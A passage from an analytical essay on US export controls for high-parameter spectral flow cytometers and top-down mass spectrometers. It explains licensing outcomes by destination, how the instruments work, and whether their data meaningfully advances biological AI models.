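Federal agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule and consider comments before issuing a final one. BIS relied on section 1762 of the Export Control Reform Act, which exempts export control rules from that procedure. It added that the rule would be exempt anyway because it involved a military or foreign affairs function of the United States. BIS also did not prepare the analysis of effects on small businesses that often accompanies a proposed rule, because the analysis was not required if no proposal was.

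BIS used its general powers under sections 1753 and 1754 of the act, which let it regulate exports, keep a control list and require licenses. It did not designate the instruments as emerging technologies under section 1758.

Publishing a proposal first would have given Chinese laboratories months to order the instruments before the requirement began. But by acting without notice, BIS settled the number 26, the two uses of "specially designed" and the medical exclusion before the manufacturers could comment in public. Their comments might have revealed some of the drafting errors.

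### Six transactions

An exporter needs a license to send a spectral cytometer to a university in Shanghai because China is outside A:1. The instrument is in 3A069 because its maker designed it for spectral analysis, regardless of how many detectors it has. It has no FDA authorization, so the exclusion does not apply. The exporter cannot use License Exception GBS because China is also outside Group B. BIS reviews the application under a presumption of denial because China is in both D:1 and D:5, and there is no exception for civilian universities. The exporter could submit evidence that the work is medical and has no military involvement, but BIS did not explain what would overcome the presumption.

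An exporter shipping the same cytometer to a university in Germany needs no license or license exception, because Germany is in A:1. The new filing duty does not apply either, because Germany is not in Group D. This holds only if the cytometer is staying in Germany. An exporter that knows its customer will send it on to Shanghai must treat the sale as an export to China.

Exporting the same cytometer to a laboratory in India requires neither a license nor a license exception, the same terms as for Germany. BIS's *U.S.-India Major Defense Partners* (2018) recognized India's membership of the Wassenaar Arrangement and moved the country from Group A:6 to A:5. The law firm Wiggin and Dana, in *Recent Rule Reduces Export License Requirements for India*, notes that the change also added India to A:1. The Export Compliance Training Institute's *India Is Movin on Up* explains that it also removed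 the X for India under NS Column 2 of the Commerce Country Chart, the column that 3A069 refers to.

If the FDA has cleared a clinical cytometer and it is on the 510(j) list, 3A069 does not cover it, even if it has 30 detectors. On BIS's account of the earlier classification, it stays in 3A999, which does not require a license for China. A company can therefore ship one to a hospital in Beijing after checking the buyer. The check matters because the Chinese military runs hospitals there, and a sale to one of them could need a license under the separate restrictions on military end users. A civilian hospital can have the machine, and the rule does not stop it from using the results to train a model.

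Suppose an instrument maker wants to show an engineer in California its unpublished production drawings for the detector array of a spectral cytometer. Because the drawings are unpublished and are technology for producing a 3A069 item, they fall under 3E069. If the engineer is a Chinese citizen without US permanent residence, showing the drawings is a deemed export to China. License Exception TSR is unavailable because China is in Country Group D:5, so the company has to apply for a license under a presumption of denial.

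The rule is stricter on deemed exports than some of the better-known chip controls. In § 742.6, BIS exempted deemed exports from its license requirements for advanced computing chips and certain chipmaking equipment, but not for laboratory instruments. A 2024 rule on quantum and other technologies also let many existing foreign employees keep their access. The January 2025 rule has no similar provision, and its savings clause covers only goods aboard a carrier. On a literal reading, from 16 January a Chinese engineer who had worked on spectral cytometers for years could not see a new production drawing until the employer had a license.

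When the rule took effect, Cambodia was in both Country Groups D:1 and D:5, so an application to export a spectral cytometer to a laboratory there faced the same presumption of denial as one for China. The United States then lifted its arms embargo on Cambodia, and BIS's *Conforming Change to the Export Administration Regulations for Cambodia* (2026) removed the country from D:5, effective 3 February 2026.

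The legal change came earlier, however. A note to the D:5 table gives precedence to the State Department's list of embargoed countries, and the department removed Cambodia from that list on 7 November 2025. BIS confirmed that the D:5 restrictions stopped applying on that date, although its table still showed an X for Cambodia for another three months. An exporter who relied on the table in December 2025 would have expected a refusal under a policy that no longer applied.

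The exporter still needs a license because Cambodia is not in A:1, and cannot use GBS because Cambodia is not in Group B. But BIS now reviews the application case by case, and § 742.4(b)(7) favors approval for civilian buyers with civilian purposes. The restrictions on military end users remain. BIS expected the change to bring in about 100 more applications a year across all kinds of goods, since exporters would have a better chance of approval.

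The State Department lifted the embargo because of Cambodia's "diligent pursuit of peace and security" and its cooperation with the United States on defense and transnational crime. These reasons are unrelated to cytometry or to Cambodia's ability to train AI models. By using the arms embargo list to decide which countries face a presumption of denial, BIS tied access to the instruments to State Department decisions made for other reasons.

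## What the controlled cytometers and mass spectrometers measure

The technical details of how an instrument measures cells or proteins determine both whether it falls under 3A069 and what kind of data it produces.

### From a tube of cells to a table of numbers

Flow cytometry starts with single cells floating in a liquid. Blood already comes in that form, but a technician has to break up a piece of tumor. The technician then adds antibodies, which are proteins that each stick to one target. One antibody might stick to CD4, a protein on the surface of some immune cells. Each kind of antibody carries its own fluorescent dye, so a cell with a lot of CD4 picks up a lot of the CD4 dye.

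The cytometer draws the cells into a narrow stream, so they pass through one or more laser beams in single file. As a cell crosses a beam, it scatters some of the light, and the dyes on it absorb some and give it off at longer wavelengths. Detectors turn each flash into an electrical pulse, and the electronics record the size of the pulse as a number. The result is a table with one row for each cell. A row with high values for CD3 and CD4 and a low value for CD8 probably represents a helper T cell. *Spectral Flow Cytometry* (Astakhova, Gubaeva and colleagues, 2025) reports that cytometers can measure more than 10,000 cells a second.

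The main difficulty is that each dye emits light over a broad range of wavelengths. A conventional cytometer therefore gives each dye its own detector. Mirrors and filters send the detector only a narrow band of light, usually 20 to 50 nanometers wide, around the wavelength where the dye is brightest. Typically, only 10 to 12 such bands fit between 350 and 850 nanometers. An average instrument for 12 dyes already needs more than 40 optical filters. Manufacturers can accommodate more dyes by adding lasers at separate points along the stream and using better filters and detectors, but the optics become complicated and expensive.

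A spectral cytometer uses a prism or grating to spread the light over a row of detectors, about 40 on average, to record each dye's whole spectrum. It can therefore distinguish two dyes that are brightest at the same wavelength if the rest of their spectra differ. Paul Robinson demonstrated the modern form of the technique in 2004. Sony's first commercial model had 32 detectors and its newer ones have up to 188, according to *A compendium of single extracellular vesicle flow cytometry*.

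Astakhova and colleagues note that spectral cytometers are cheaper to manufacture than conventional ones because they do not need elaborate filters. The controlled design is therefore not necessarily harder to build, although it relies more on software.

### Spectral unmixing

The software has to work out how much of each dye was on the cell from the mixed light that reached the detectors. The usual model is

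y = Mx + e

Here y is the list of detector readings for one cell, x is the unknown amount of each dye, and e is noise. M is a table with a row for each detector and a column for each dye. Each column is one dye's reference spectrum, which the laboratory obtains by measuring cells or beads stained with that dye alone.

Conventional cytometers need a similar correction, called compensation, because some of each dye's light leaks into its neighbors' detectors. *Immunophenotype Discovery, Hierarchical Organization, and Template-Based Classification of Flow Cytometry Samples* uses the same equation for that case. With as many detectors as dyes, M is square, and the software can simply invert it. A spectral cytometer has more detectors than dyes, so there are more equations than unknowns, and noise means that no x will usually satisfy all of them exactly. The most common answer is ordinary least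 squares, which picks the x that makes the sum of the squared errors as small as possible:

x̂ = (MᵀM)⁻¹Mᵀy

Suppose a cell carries 1,000 units of dye A and 500 of dye B, and three detectors measure it. Without noise, the detectors would read 650, 450 and 400. With a little noise, they read 660, 440 and 405.

| Detector | Share of dye A's light | Share of dye B's light | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
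| 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 660 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 440 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 405 |

Writing a and b for the two unknown amounts, the least-squares formula reduces to two equations:

0.46a + 0.21b = 568.5

0.21a + 0.46b = 441

The 0.46 on the first line is 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1², and the 568.5 is the sum of the readings, each multiplied by dye A's share. The solution is a ≈ 1,008 and b ≈ 498, close to the true amounts.

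If we replace dye B with one whose spectrum is much more like dye A's (shares of 0.5, 0.35 and 0.15) and keep the amounts of dye and the noise the same, the estimates become 1,083 and 418. The error grows about tenfold for dye A and about fiftyfold for the second dye, because the software can hardly separate the light from the two dyes. More detectors help if they pick up wavelengths where the spectra differ, but they can't separate dyes with identical spectra.

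The reference spectra cause much of the trouble. Tandem dyes, which pass energy from one fluorescent molecule to another, vary between batches and break down over time, so laboratories have to keep remeasuring their spectra. Cells also glow slightly on their own. The software can treat this glow as one more dye, but Astakhova and colleagues warn that a single glow spectrum is not enough for mixed samples such as tissue, where different cell types glow differently.

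An instrument with 184 fluorescence channels therefore does not measure 184 proteins. The largest panel in the review has 50 colors, and its developers ran it on a Sony ID7000 and a BD FACSDiscover S8. The review cites the limited supply of antibodies with suitable dyes as one of the main obstacles to larger panels. Collecting such data on a large scale would require a steady supply of those antibodies as well as the machine, and 3A069 covers only the machine.

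### How much data a cytometer produces

In its press release, BIS (2025) wrote that the controlled cytometers let scientists "rapidly produce large, high-information biological datasets". The arithmetic supports "large". At 10,000 cells a second, an hour of measurement gives

10,000 × 3,600 = 36 million cells

and at 40 markers per cell

36 million × 40 = 1.44 billion values

At four bytes per value, that is about 5.8 gigabytes. Some machines are much faster. The 2025 *Form 10-K* of the American manufacturer Cytek Biosciences, its annual report to US securities regulators, lists a maximum of 65,000 events a second for its Aurora Evo. At that speed, measuring 50 markers for an hour would produce 11.7 billion values.

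These are upper limits. A laboratory spends much of its time staining samples, running controls and cleaning the machine, and it discards readings from debris, dead cells and pairs of cells stuck together. A small biopsy may contain far fewer than 36 million cells.

A conventional cytometer with 20 markers would produce 720 million values in the same hour, so it could match the spectral machine's output by running for two hours. But it could not measure 40 markers on the same cell. If each marker were either present or absent, 20 markers could distinguish about a million kinds of cell and 40 could distinguish about a trillion. Most of those combinations never occur, but some cell types take many markers to identify. Astakhova and colleagues cite a recommendation of at least seven markers for regulatory T cells, which restrain immune responses, and more than ten for certain rare B cells.

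A laboratory can partly get around this by splitting a sample into several tubes, measuring a different set of markers in each, and repeating a few markers in every tube so that it can match up similar cells. It then has to infer which of the other markers occur together. Spectral cytometry reduces the need for such inferences and uses less of the sample, according to *Beyond the Limits* (Czechowska, Bonilla and colleagues, 2025), a review whose authors include a Cytek employee.

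A large number of cells can also make a dataset seem more informative than it is. Thirty-six million cells from one blood donor describe one immune system on one day in great detail. For many purposes a researcher would probably prefer 100,000 cells from each of 360 people, which is the same total but takes far more work to collect. Much of that work is recruiting donors and preparing samples, which a faster cytometer does not speed up.

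### Which cytometers are over the line

The table compares the detector counts of some named instruments with the 26-detector threshold. The counts are for full configurations, but those for the spectral models exclude the detectors for scattered light. The Guava easyCyte figure comes from Cytek Biosciences, and Astakhova and colleagues compiled the others for their review.

| Instrument | Maker | Type | Detectors or channels | Meets the description in 3A069? |
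|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guava easyCyte | Cytek | Conventional | Up to 14 measurements | No |
| CytoFLEX LX | Beckman Coulter | Conventional | 21 | No |
| ZE5 | Bio-Rad | Conventional | 30 | Yes, by count |
| FACSymphony A5 | BD | Conventional | 30, plus 20 optional | Yes, by count |
| SA3800 | Sony | Spectral | 32 | Yes, on both tests |
| Northern Lights | Cytek | Spectral | 38 | Yes, on both tests |
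| FACSymphony A5 SE | BD | Spectral | 48 | Yes, on both tests |
| Attune Xenith | Thermo Fisher | Spectral | 51 | Yes, on both tests |
| Aurora | Cytek | Spectral | 64 | Yes, on both tests |
| NovoCyte Opteon | Agilent | Spectral | 73 | Yes, on both tests |
| ID7000 | Sony | Spectral | 184 | Yes, on both tests |

The last column does not reflect where the instrument comes from. Sony is a Japanese company, so its instruments may not be subject to the EAR. Chinese companies also advertise spectral cytometers with 38 and 64 channels, according to the US-China Business Council's *USCBC Comment on Controls on Certain Laboratory Equipment and Related Technology* (2025).

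Among these instruments, the threshold of 26 falls in a gap between 21 and 30, which may be why BIS chose it. Whether detectors for scattered light count doesn't change any of the classifications. The ZE5 would still be above the threshold with two or three fewer detectors counted, and the CytoFLEX LX would still be below it with two or three more.

Every spectral model in the table has enough detectors to be controlled on that basis alone, so the separate test for spectral design matters mainly for smaller versions. Cytek, for example, sells the Northern Lights with one to three lasers, and a version with fewer lasers and detectors would still be controlled as a spectral cytometer. A conventional model is no longer covered by the entry if enough detectors are removed, so an exporter has to count the detectors in the machine it is shipping and cannot rely on the model name.

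BIS had a good reason to include conventional machines: a rule that covered only spectral ones would have left buyers an almost equally good alternative. Heubeck and colleagues, whose work the review describes, ran panels of 25 and 26 colors on the conventional FACSymphony A5 and the spectral Aurora. The two instruments' estimates of each cell type's frequency had correlations of at least 0.989.

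The same comparison suggests that a laboratory using a conventional machine with 25 detectors, just under the threshold, would lose little when working with about 25 colors. The difference is greater at 40 colors or more, which the published panels reach only on spectral instruments. The largest conventional panel mentioned in the review has 28 colors, and most users measure about 10 things at once. The threshold therefore affects the most ambitious laboratories but not most routine cytometry.

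Cytek's Amnis ImageStream is harder to classify. It photographs each cell as it flows past, in up to 12 channels, well under 26. But Cytek calls it "multispectral", and its software corrects for overlap between the channels. The entry does not define "spectral analysis". If the term means recording a dye's whole spectrum and unmixing it, the ImageStream is probably not controlled, but a cautious exporter might want BIS to confirm that.

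### Mass cytometry and DNA tags

Mass cytometry labels the antibodies with heavy-metal isotopes instead of dyes. These isotopes are mostly rare earths, which cells do not normally contain. The instrument burns each cell in a hot plasma and uses a mass spectrometer to count the metal atoms. Because the isotopes differ clearly in mass, their signals need much less correction for overlap, and the instrument can measure dozens of markers on one cell. Astakhova and colleagues list its drawbacks as low speed, high cost, limited supplies and an inability to sort cells, because it destroys them.

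It is not clear whether a mass cytometer needs a license under 3A069, because the rule does not mention the technique. The paragraph on cytometers fits better than the one on mass spectrometers, which does not seem to apply because a mass cytometer has no liquid chromatography column and does not analyze whole proteins. A mass cytometer may have only one physical detector, which registers the isotopes one after another, but it records each isotope in its own channel, and the entry counts "detectors or channels". It also measures several characteristics of individual cells at once, as BIS says the controlled cytometers do.

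The wording probably covers mass cytometers, mainly because it uses the word "channels". But "flow cytometer" usually means an instrument that measures light. If the term is read that way, a mass cytometer would presumably stay in 3A999 and would not need a license for China.

A technique called CITE-seq avoids the problem. Researchers label the antibodies with short pieces of DNA and count them with a DNA sequencer, which 3A069 does not cover. CITE-seq can measure over a hundred proteins on each cell, together with the cell's RNA. It usually handles thousands of cells in an experiment, compared with millions for cytometry, and costs much more per cell. But a laboratory that wanted many measurements of each cell, and could manage with fewer cells, might not need a controlled cytometer.

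RNA measurements alone are a weaker substitute because the amount of RNA for a protein is a poor predictor of the amount of the protein. This is one reason researchers check RNA results with cytometry.

### Bottom-up and top-down proteomics

In the mass spectrometers that 3A069 covers, the liquid chromatography column separates proteins because some cling to its packing more than others. The liquid then sprays out through a fine, electrically charged tip. As the droplets dry, they leave proteins carrying extra protons, and the spectrometer measures these charged molecules with electric or magnetic fields. It can then select one kind of molecule, break it up and measure the pieces. Software compares the results with databases of known protein sequences.

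Most laboratories first use an enzyme to cut the proteins into peptides, an approach called bottom-up proteomics. *Top-down proteomics* (Roberts, Loo and colleagues, 2024) explains that peptides, typically lighter than 3,000 daltons, are easier to separate, charge and break up than whole proteins. (A dalton is about the mass of a hydrogen atom.) The software for bottom-up proteomics is also more mature.

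However, cutting proteins up destroys information about which features occurred together on one molecule. A single gene can produce many forms of its protein, called proteoforms. They arise from differences in the gene, different ways of editing the RNA, and chemical groups that the cell attaches later, such as phosphates.

Suppose a protein has two places where a phosphate can attach, and each place is occupied in half of the molecules. Half of the molecules might carry both phosphates and the other half none, or every molecule might carry exactly one, half of them at the first place and half at the second. If the enzyme cuts the protein between the two places, bottom-up proteomics shows each place half occupied in both cases.

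Top-down proteomics keeps the protein whole and can tell these cases apart. A phosphate group adds about 80 daltons. In the first case, the spectrometer detects two masses, that of the bare protein and one about 160 daltons higher. In the second, it detects one mass, about 80 daltons above the bare protein. The two proteoforms in the second case have the same mass, so the instrument has to break them up to locate the phosphate. A protein with ten sites where a phosphate can attach could have 1,024 different combinations, and which one it has can affect what it does.

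Top-down datasets are still fairly small. Roberts and colleagues describe an atlas of human blood and bone marrow with about 30,000 proteoforms, and a study of colorectal cancer cells that found more than 23,000 proteoforms of 2,332 proteins. Most of the proteoforms in the cancer study were lighter than 20,000 daltons, while the average human protein is about 55,000. Larger proteins are harder to detect above the noise because their signal is spread over more charges and isotopes. Each measurement is detailed, but BIS's concern about "large amounts" of data fits cytometers better than this method.

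### Why whole proteins need high resolution

A mass spectrometer does not measure mass directly. It measures the ratio of a molecule's mass to its charge, written m/z. For a protein of mass M that has picked up z protons, each weighing 1.00728 daltons,

m/z = (M + 1.00728z) / z

A protein of 20,000 daltons with 20 added protons has a mass-to-charge ratio of (20,000 + 20.15) / 20, or about 1,001.0. A small molecule of 1,000 daltons with one added proton has the same ratio, so the software needs the charge to calculate the mass.

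Isotopes provide one way to find the charge, z. About 1 percent of carbon atoms are carbon-13, which is roughly one dalton heavier than ordinary carbon. Molecules of the same protein therefore contain different numbers of heavy atoms and appear as a row of peaks. The peaks are one dalton apart in mass, so they are 1/z apart in m/z. The gap is 1 for the small molecule and 1/20, or 0.05, for the protein with 20 charges.

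Resolving power is the measured m/z divided by the smallest difference that the instrument can separate. To see gaps of 0.05 at an m/z of 1,001, it has to be at least

1,001 / 0.05 ≈ 20,000

and preferably higher, because at that level neighboring peaks still run into each other. A 2,000-dalton peptide with two charges also appears at about 1,001, but its peaks are 0.5 apart, so a resolving power of 2,000 is enough. More generally, the minimum is roughly equal to the molecule's mass in daltons, whatever its charge. By that rule the average human protein needs about 55,000.

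For example, the manufacturer SCIEX measured the protein IGF-1 at an m/z of 1,139.82 with a charge of 8 in *Top-down proteomics driven by high-sensitivity CID and EAD LC-MS/MS fragmentation* (2026). Multiplying the m/z by 8 and subtracting the mass of the eight protons gives about 9,110 daltons, in line with the company's figure of 9.1 kilodaltons. Separating the protein's isotope peaks would take a resolving power of at least about 9,000.

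Software can work out a protein's mass without high resolution by comparing peaks, because the same protein usually appears with several different charges. The 20,000-dalton protein with 19 protons appears at about 1,053.6, and only one combination of mass and charges fits both that peak and the one at 1,001.0. This gives an average mass, which is accurate enough to detect an extra phosphate but not always a change of a single dalton. The method becomes unreliable when the peaks of many proteins overlap, as they do in most biological samples.

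### Which mass spectrometers are "specially designed" for top-down work?

Roberts and colleagues list several common types of high-resolution instrument, including Orbitraps, which measure how ions oscillate around a central electrode, and time-of-flight instruments, which measure how long ions take to cover a set distance. The entry requires a maker's development work to be specific to top-down analysis, which can be hard to judge because many of these machines also have other uses.

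Thermo Fisher's Orbitrap Exploris instruments seem the least likely to be controlled. The company describes them as suitable for various applications and recommends the Exploris 480 for measuring amounts of protein. A laboratory could probably still use an Exploris for at least some top-down work.

*Performance Evaluation of the Q Exactive HF Hybrid Quadrupole-Orbitrap Mass Spectrometer* (Damoc, Yip and colleagues, 2015), a poster by Thermo Fisher employees, describes tests of an older company model for high-throughput top-down proteomics. If such tests took place before serial production, they might count as part of the machine's development. Even so, they would show that the company checked whether the machine could do top-down work, not that it gave the machine special properties for that work.

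Bruker's timsTOF is a clearer case. In *Characterizing the top-down sequencing of protein ions prior to mobility separation*, Graham, Lawlor and Borotto (2023) studied a new way of breaking up whole proteins inside a timsTOF. If users worked out the method on an existing machine, the method is little evidence of why Bruker designed the machine as it did.

The strongest candidate is Thermo Fisher's Tribrid line, which combines three kinds of mass analyzer or filter in one instrument. For one of these instruments, Thermo Fisher offers an option that extends the range to an m/z of 8,000, and advertises it for whole proteins and top-down analysis. Peptides do not need such a high range, so the option looks more like a property "peculiarly responsible" for work on whole proteins. But that work also includes weighing a protein without breaking it up, which Roberts and colleagues do not count as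 top-down. If the option brings the instrument under the entry, the same instrument without it might not need a license.

The methods instruments use to break up proteins raise similar questions. The standard method, colliding the molecules with gas, also works on peptides. Firing electrons at the molecules, or transferring electrons to them, often reveals more of a whole protein's sequence, but researchers use these methods on peptides too. A feature that strips charges from the fragments of large proteins so that their peaks overlap less might be a better sign that an instrument was designed for top-down analysis, since peptides have few charges.

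The entry also refers specifically to liquid chromatography. Top-down researchers can instead separate proteins with an electric field in a thin tube (capillary electrophoresis) or spray a sample straight into the spectrometer. A system designed only for one of these alternatives would seem to fall outside the entry, even if it analyzed whole proteins just as well. This may matter little in practice, because many spectrometers work with more than one kind of separation equipment, but it adds to the uncertainty over what an exporter has to classify.

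Neither BIS guidance on which models qualify nor the manufacturers' own classifications appear to have been published. A company can ask BIS for a formal ruling, but BIS sends it to that company, so competitors and customers may never learn of it. Two manufacturers could reach different conclusions about very similar instruments.

Depending on how broadly the entry is read, it might cover only a few models or options, or much of the high-end proteomics market. BIS described the controls as "narrowly focused on a subset of biotechnology equipment", which favors the narrow reading. If that reading is right, Chinese laboratories could still buy general-purpose instruments capable of at least some top-down work, and the mass spectrometer control would probably do little to limit who can collect top-down data.

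### What laboratories use the instruments for

Most published work with either kind of instrument is medical or basic research. The US-China Business Council calls the instruments' uses "overwhelmingly civilian" and gives cancer research and drug development as examples. The council represents companies that sell to China and wants looser controls, but the scientific reviews give much the same impression. Cytek Biosciences counts more than 3,500 peer-reviewed articles relating to its spectral products since 2017, on subjects such as cancer, infectious diseases and immunology.

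One important clinical use is looking for the few leukemia cells that survive treatment. Czechowska and colleagues describe a 24-color test for acute myeloid leukemia that can detect fewer than 2 cancer cells in 10,000. Some tests for another leukemia can detect fewer than 1 in 100,000. Measuring many markers in one tube is especially useful here because a sample taken after chemotherapy may contain few cells, and children can give only small samples.

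Spectral cytometers also help doctors monitor CAR-T therapy, in which a laboratory modifies a patient's own immune cells to attack a cancer. The cancer sometimes returns without CD19, the protein that many of these treatments target. A test that looks only for CD19 would miss it, so newer panels include several other markers. Researchers have used large panels to look for features of the modified cells that predict which patients will respond.

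Some uses are closer to BIS's concerns. An optional detector for Cytek's spectral instruments can pick up particles as small as 70 nanometers, including viruses, while most cytometers cannot detect anything smaller than about 500 nanometers. The detector is useful for studying the vesicles that cells release into the blood, and presumably for vaccine research. A weapons program might also want to count viruses, but it could do that in other ways.

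Top-down proteomics is at an earlier stage in medicine. Roberts and colleagues describe studies of troponin, a heart muscle protein. The number of phosphates attached to it may help doctors recognize chronic heart failure. Drug companies use the method to check antibody-drug conjugates, antibodies that carry a cancer drug to a tumor. The companies need to know how many drug molecules each antibody carries, which is easier to measure when the antibody is intact. Researchers have also found a proteoform in meningitis bacteria that is associated with the bacteria entering the bloodstream. Such findings could help with treatments, and they are also an example of why officials regard the field as dual-use.

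The rule's exclusion for FDA-authorized devices does not yet seem to help with any clinical use of spectral cytometry. According to a review by Czechowska and colleagues, no spectral cytometer had FDA approval for diagnosis as of mid-2025, and Cytek was still planning to seek US approval for some of its products when it filed its report for 2025. Czechowska and colleagues also write that none had approval in the European Union, which conflicts with Cytek's statement in the filing that a clinical version of its Northern Lights cytometer was registered there in November 2023.

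Cytek Biosciences has also registered that version in China as a diagnostic medical device. A hospital in Shanghai can legally use it to test patients, but an American exporter would still need a license to send one there.

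## Whether data from these instruments makes biological AI more capable

BIS argues that the instruments generate datasets, that the datasets can be used to train AI models, and that the models can provide a military capability. The first step is easy to accept, since a spectral cytometer can record tens of millions of cells in an hour. On the second, BIS wrote only that the data is "suitable for use to facilitate the development of AI and biological design tools", which is true of almost any biological measurement. The case for the rule depends on whether such data has made models better at anything, and whether developers could have achieved the same improvement without it.

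### What the leading models learned from

Genome models are trained mainly on DNA sequences. The training set for *Gene42* (2025) was the human reference genome, cut into 3.5 million stretches that total 14.5 billion DNA letters. The genome has about 3 billion letters, so the stretches presumably overlap. Another model, Nucleotide Transformer, was trained on the genomes of more than 850 species. According to *RAGenome* (2026), models trained on many species did better at most tasks than models trained only on human DNA.

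Evo 2, from the Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organization in California, had far more data. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues describe a set of 8.8 trillion DNA letters from bacteria, archaea, eukaryotes (which include plants and animals) and the viruses that infect bacteria. The previous version, Evo 1, learned from about 300 billion letters, according to *Evaluating DNA function understanding in genomic language models using evolutionarily implausible sequences* (2025), so the collection grew almost thirtyfold.

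Protein models depend on sequencers too, because most known protein sequences are translations of sequenced genes. EvolutionaryScale trained its ESM3 model on about 2.8 billion such sequences. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 relied on the Protein Data Bank, as AlphaFold 2 had.

Most cell models are trained on RNA data. *LLM4Cell* (2025), a survey, reports that a typical dataset covers 1 million to 100 million cells. The Arc Institute's State model used data from more than 100 million. Some of it came from Tahoe-100M, a dataset that a company made by treating 100 million cancer cells with about 1,100 drugs and then measuring their RNA.

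| Model | Subject | Training data | Main source of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene42 | Genomes | 14.5 billion DNA letters | DNA sequencers |
| Nucleotide Transformer | Genomes | Genomes of more than 850 species | DNA sequencers |
| Evo 2 | Genomes | 8.8 trillion DNA letters | DNA sequencers |
| ESM3 | Proteins | About 2.8 billion protein sequences, plus structures | DNA sequencers, with most structures predicted by other models |
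| AlphaFold 3 | Structures | Roughly 180,000 measured structures, plus sequences and predicted structures | X-ray equipment, electron microscopes and DNA sequencers |
| CellFM | Cells | RNA in 100 million human cells | DNA sequencers |
| State | Cells | RNA in about 170 million untreated cells and more than 100 million treated ones | DNA sequencers |
| CytoBERT | Immune cells | Proteins in about 50 million cells | Mass cytometers |

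DNA sequencers contributed data to every model here except CytoBERT. None of the models was trained on data from spectral cytometry, the main target of 3A069, or from top-down proteomics.

The instruments do have an indirect role. Laboratories often use a cell sorter to pick out a rare cell type or discard dead cells before sequencing the RNA of the cells they keep. But this sorting usually takes only a few fluorescent colors, and the data that reaches the model still comes from the sequencer.

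### A model trained on cytometry data

CytoBERT (Qadri, Hiller and colleagues, 2026) is close to the kind of model that BIS's argument depends on. It was trained on mass cytometer measurements from 15 human datasets in ImmPort, a public archive of immunology data. Mass cytometers may or may not fall under 3A069.

The model receives each cell as a list of markers with a level for each. The researchers divided the levels into ten bins. During training, the software hides a quarter of the levels that are above zero, and the model assigns a probability to each bin using the markers that remain visible. Training then reduces

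loss = −(1/n) Σ log p(correct bin)

where n is the number of hidden levels. A model that guessed evenly among the ten bins would have a loss of −log(0.1), or about 2.3. To do better, it has to learn which proteins tend to occur together on a cell.

The researchers then trained the model further to classify blood and tissue samples by disease. They took 512 cells at a time from a sample, averaged the model's representations of them and used the average to predict, for example, how severe a patient's COVID-19 was. The seven test datasets covered 396 people. CytoBERT had a better average rank than three alternatives, including a simple regression on average marker levels and the same network without the earlier training, but the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.093).

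There are some signs that the earlier training helped. The clearest gains came on two datasets that CytoBERT had not seen before, as one would expect if it had learned something general about immune cells. Still, if a simple regression performs about as well, 50 million cells of cytometry data have not yet added much capability.

Fifty million cells is also a small number for a modern cytometer. At 10,000 cells a second, one machine could record that many in about 83 minutes, though mass cytometers are slower. Instrument speed therefore probably isn't what keeps such models small. Qadri and colleagues point to the lack of standards. Laboratories choose different markers and label them differently, and the team had to reconcile 220 distinct markers before training. They mention only two earlier models of the same general kind. One, cyMAE, works only with a fixed set of 30 markers, and the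 developers of the other, ImmuneFM, did not release a working version.

This helps BIS's case in one respect. A government could measure the same 40 markers in the same way on tens of thousands of people, which would avoid the problem of standards and produce a collection that the public archives cannot match. Spectral cytometers would be well suited to this work. But the government could also measure 25 markers on a conventional cytometer just under the threshold. Nobody seems to have tested whether a model would perform much worse without the other 15 markers.

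Top-down proteomics does not appear to have even a model like CytoBERT. Researchers have trained models to identify peptides from their mass spectra, but they used bottom-up data, which laboratories can collect with instruments the entry does not cover. The largest top-down collections are tiny compared with the billions of sequences used to train ESM3, so a developer would currently have little to train on even without the rule.

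### Evidence that models lack data

The best case for the rule starts from the view that biological AI is short of data more than computing power or algorithms. *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), from NTI, a US nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, calls data "a critical bottleneck". It says that scientists still collect most large datasets for conventional research rather than in the way that would most improve a model. NTI also expects gaps in data to widen the divide between open and proprietary models.

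Access to instruments will matter more than it does today if the best future models depend on private measurements. Denying one laboratory a cytometer has little effect if others publish the same kind of measurements, but a military or company that collects data for its own model has no reason to publish it.

Protein measurements seem like they could improve cell models more than other biological models, because RNA is a poor guide to a cell's proteins. *LLM4Cell* finds that cell models transfer well to tasks such as labeling cell types but "lack explicit biological grounding". A large set of protein measurements on cells before and after treatment might help with that. Tahoe-100M also gives some support to BIS, because developers paid for new measurements when they could have trained on existing ones, although the machines they paid for were sequencers.

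Evo 2 provides more direct evidence that a model can fail because it lacks the right data. As a safety precaution, its developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes from its training data. Brixi and colleagues found that the model predicted such sequences poorly, despite training on trillions of letters of DNA from other organisms. Its scores had no correlation with measurements of how mutations affect the proteins of viruses that infect humans. For bacterial and human proteins, however, its scores were competitive with those of the best protein models of the same general type.

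This is good evidence that withholding data can limit a capability. It is much weaker evidence for controlling cytometers, because the missing data consisted of DNA sequences. The developers also removed one category of data completely, whereas an export control makes new data harder to collect but doesn't remove existing data.

Another credible view is that biology has more data than it can use. When Anthropic (2026) announced partnerships with two research institutes, it described the "fundamental bottleneck" as turning abundant data into validated insights. Anthropic sells AI models that interpret data, so it has a commercial reason to see the problem that way. NTI names another constraint besides data, the gap between what AI can compute and what a laboratory can physically do.

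The disagreement is probably smaller than it looks. Sequences are abundant, and so are RNA counts from untreated cells. Developers lack labeled data, which pairs a mutation or other change with its measured effect, so the most important data question for the rule may be about cell sorters.

### Sort-based screening of protein variants

Sort-based screening, the method in the earlier antibody example, uses a cell sorter to divide cells among several tubes by brightness. The range of brightness for each tube is called a gate. A sequencer then shows which variants are in each tube. A laboratory can test tens of thousands of variants together this way, as long as the property of interest shows up as light.

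A simple estimate of a variant's brightness is

brightness = Σ (share of the variant's cells in a gate) × (average brightness of that gate)

Suppose 10 percent of a variant's cells went into a gate with an average brightness of 2 on a logarithmic scale, 30 percent into a gate averaging 3, and 60 percent into a gate averaging 4. The variant's estimated brightness is 0.2 + 0.9 + 2.4 = 3.5. Before this calculation, the researchers have to convert counts of DNA readings into counts of cells, because they may sequence one tube more thoroughly than another.

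A well-known example is *Local fitness landscape of the green fluorescent protein* (Sarkisyan, Bolotin and colleagues, 2016). Green fluorescent protein (GFP) comes from a jellyfish, and biologists widely use it as a harmless label. It suits the method because the property of interest is its glow. The team made random mutations, averaging 3.7 per gene, and measured the glow produced by 56,086 different DNA sequences, which encoded 51,715 different proteins.

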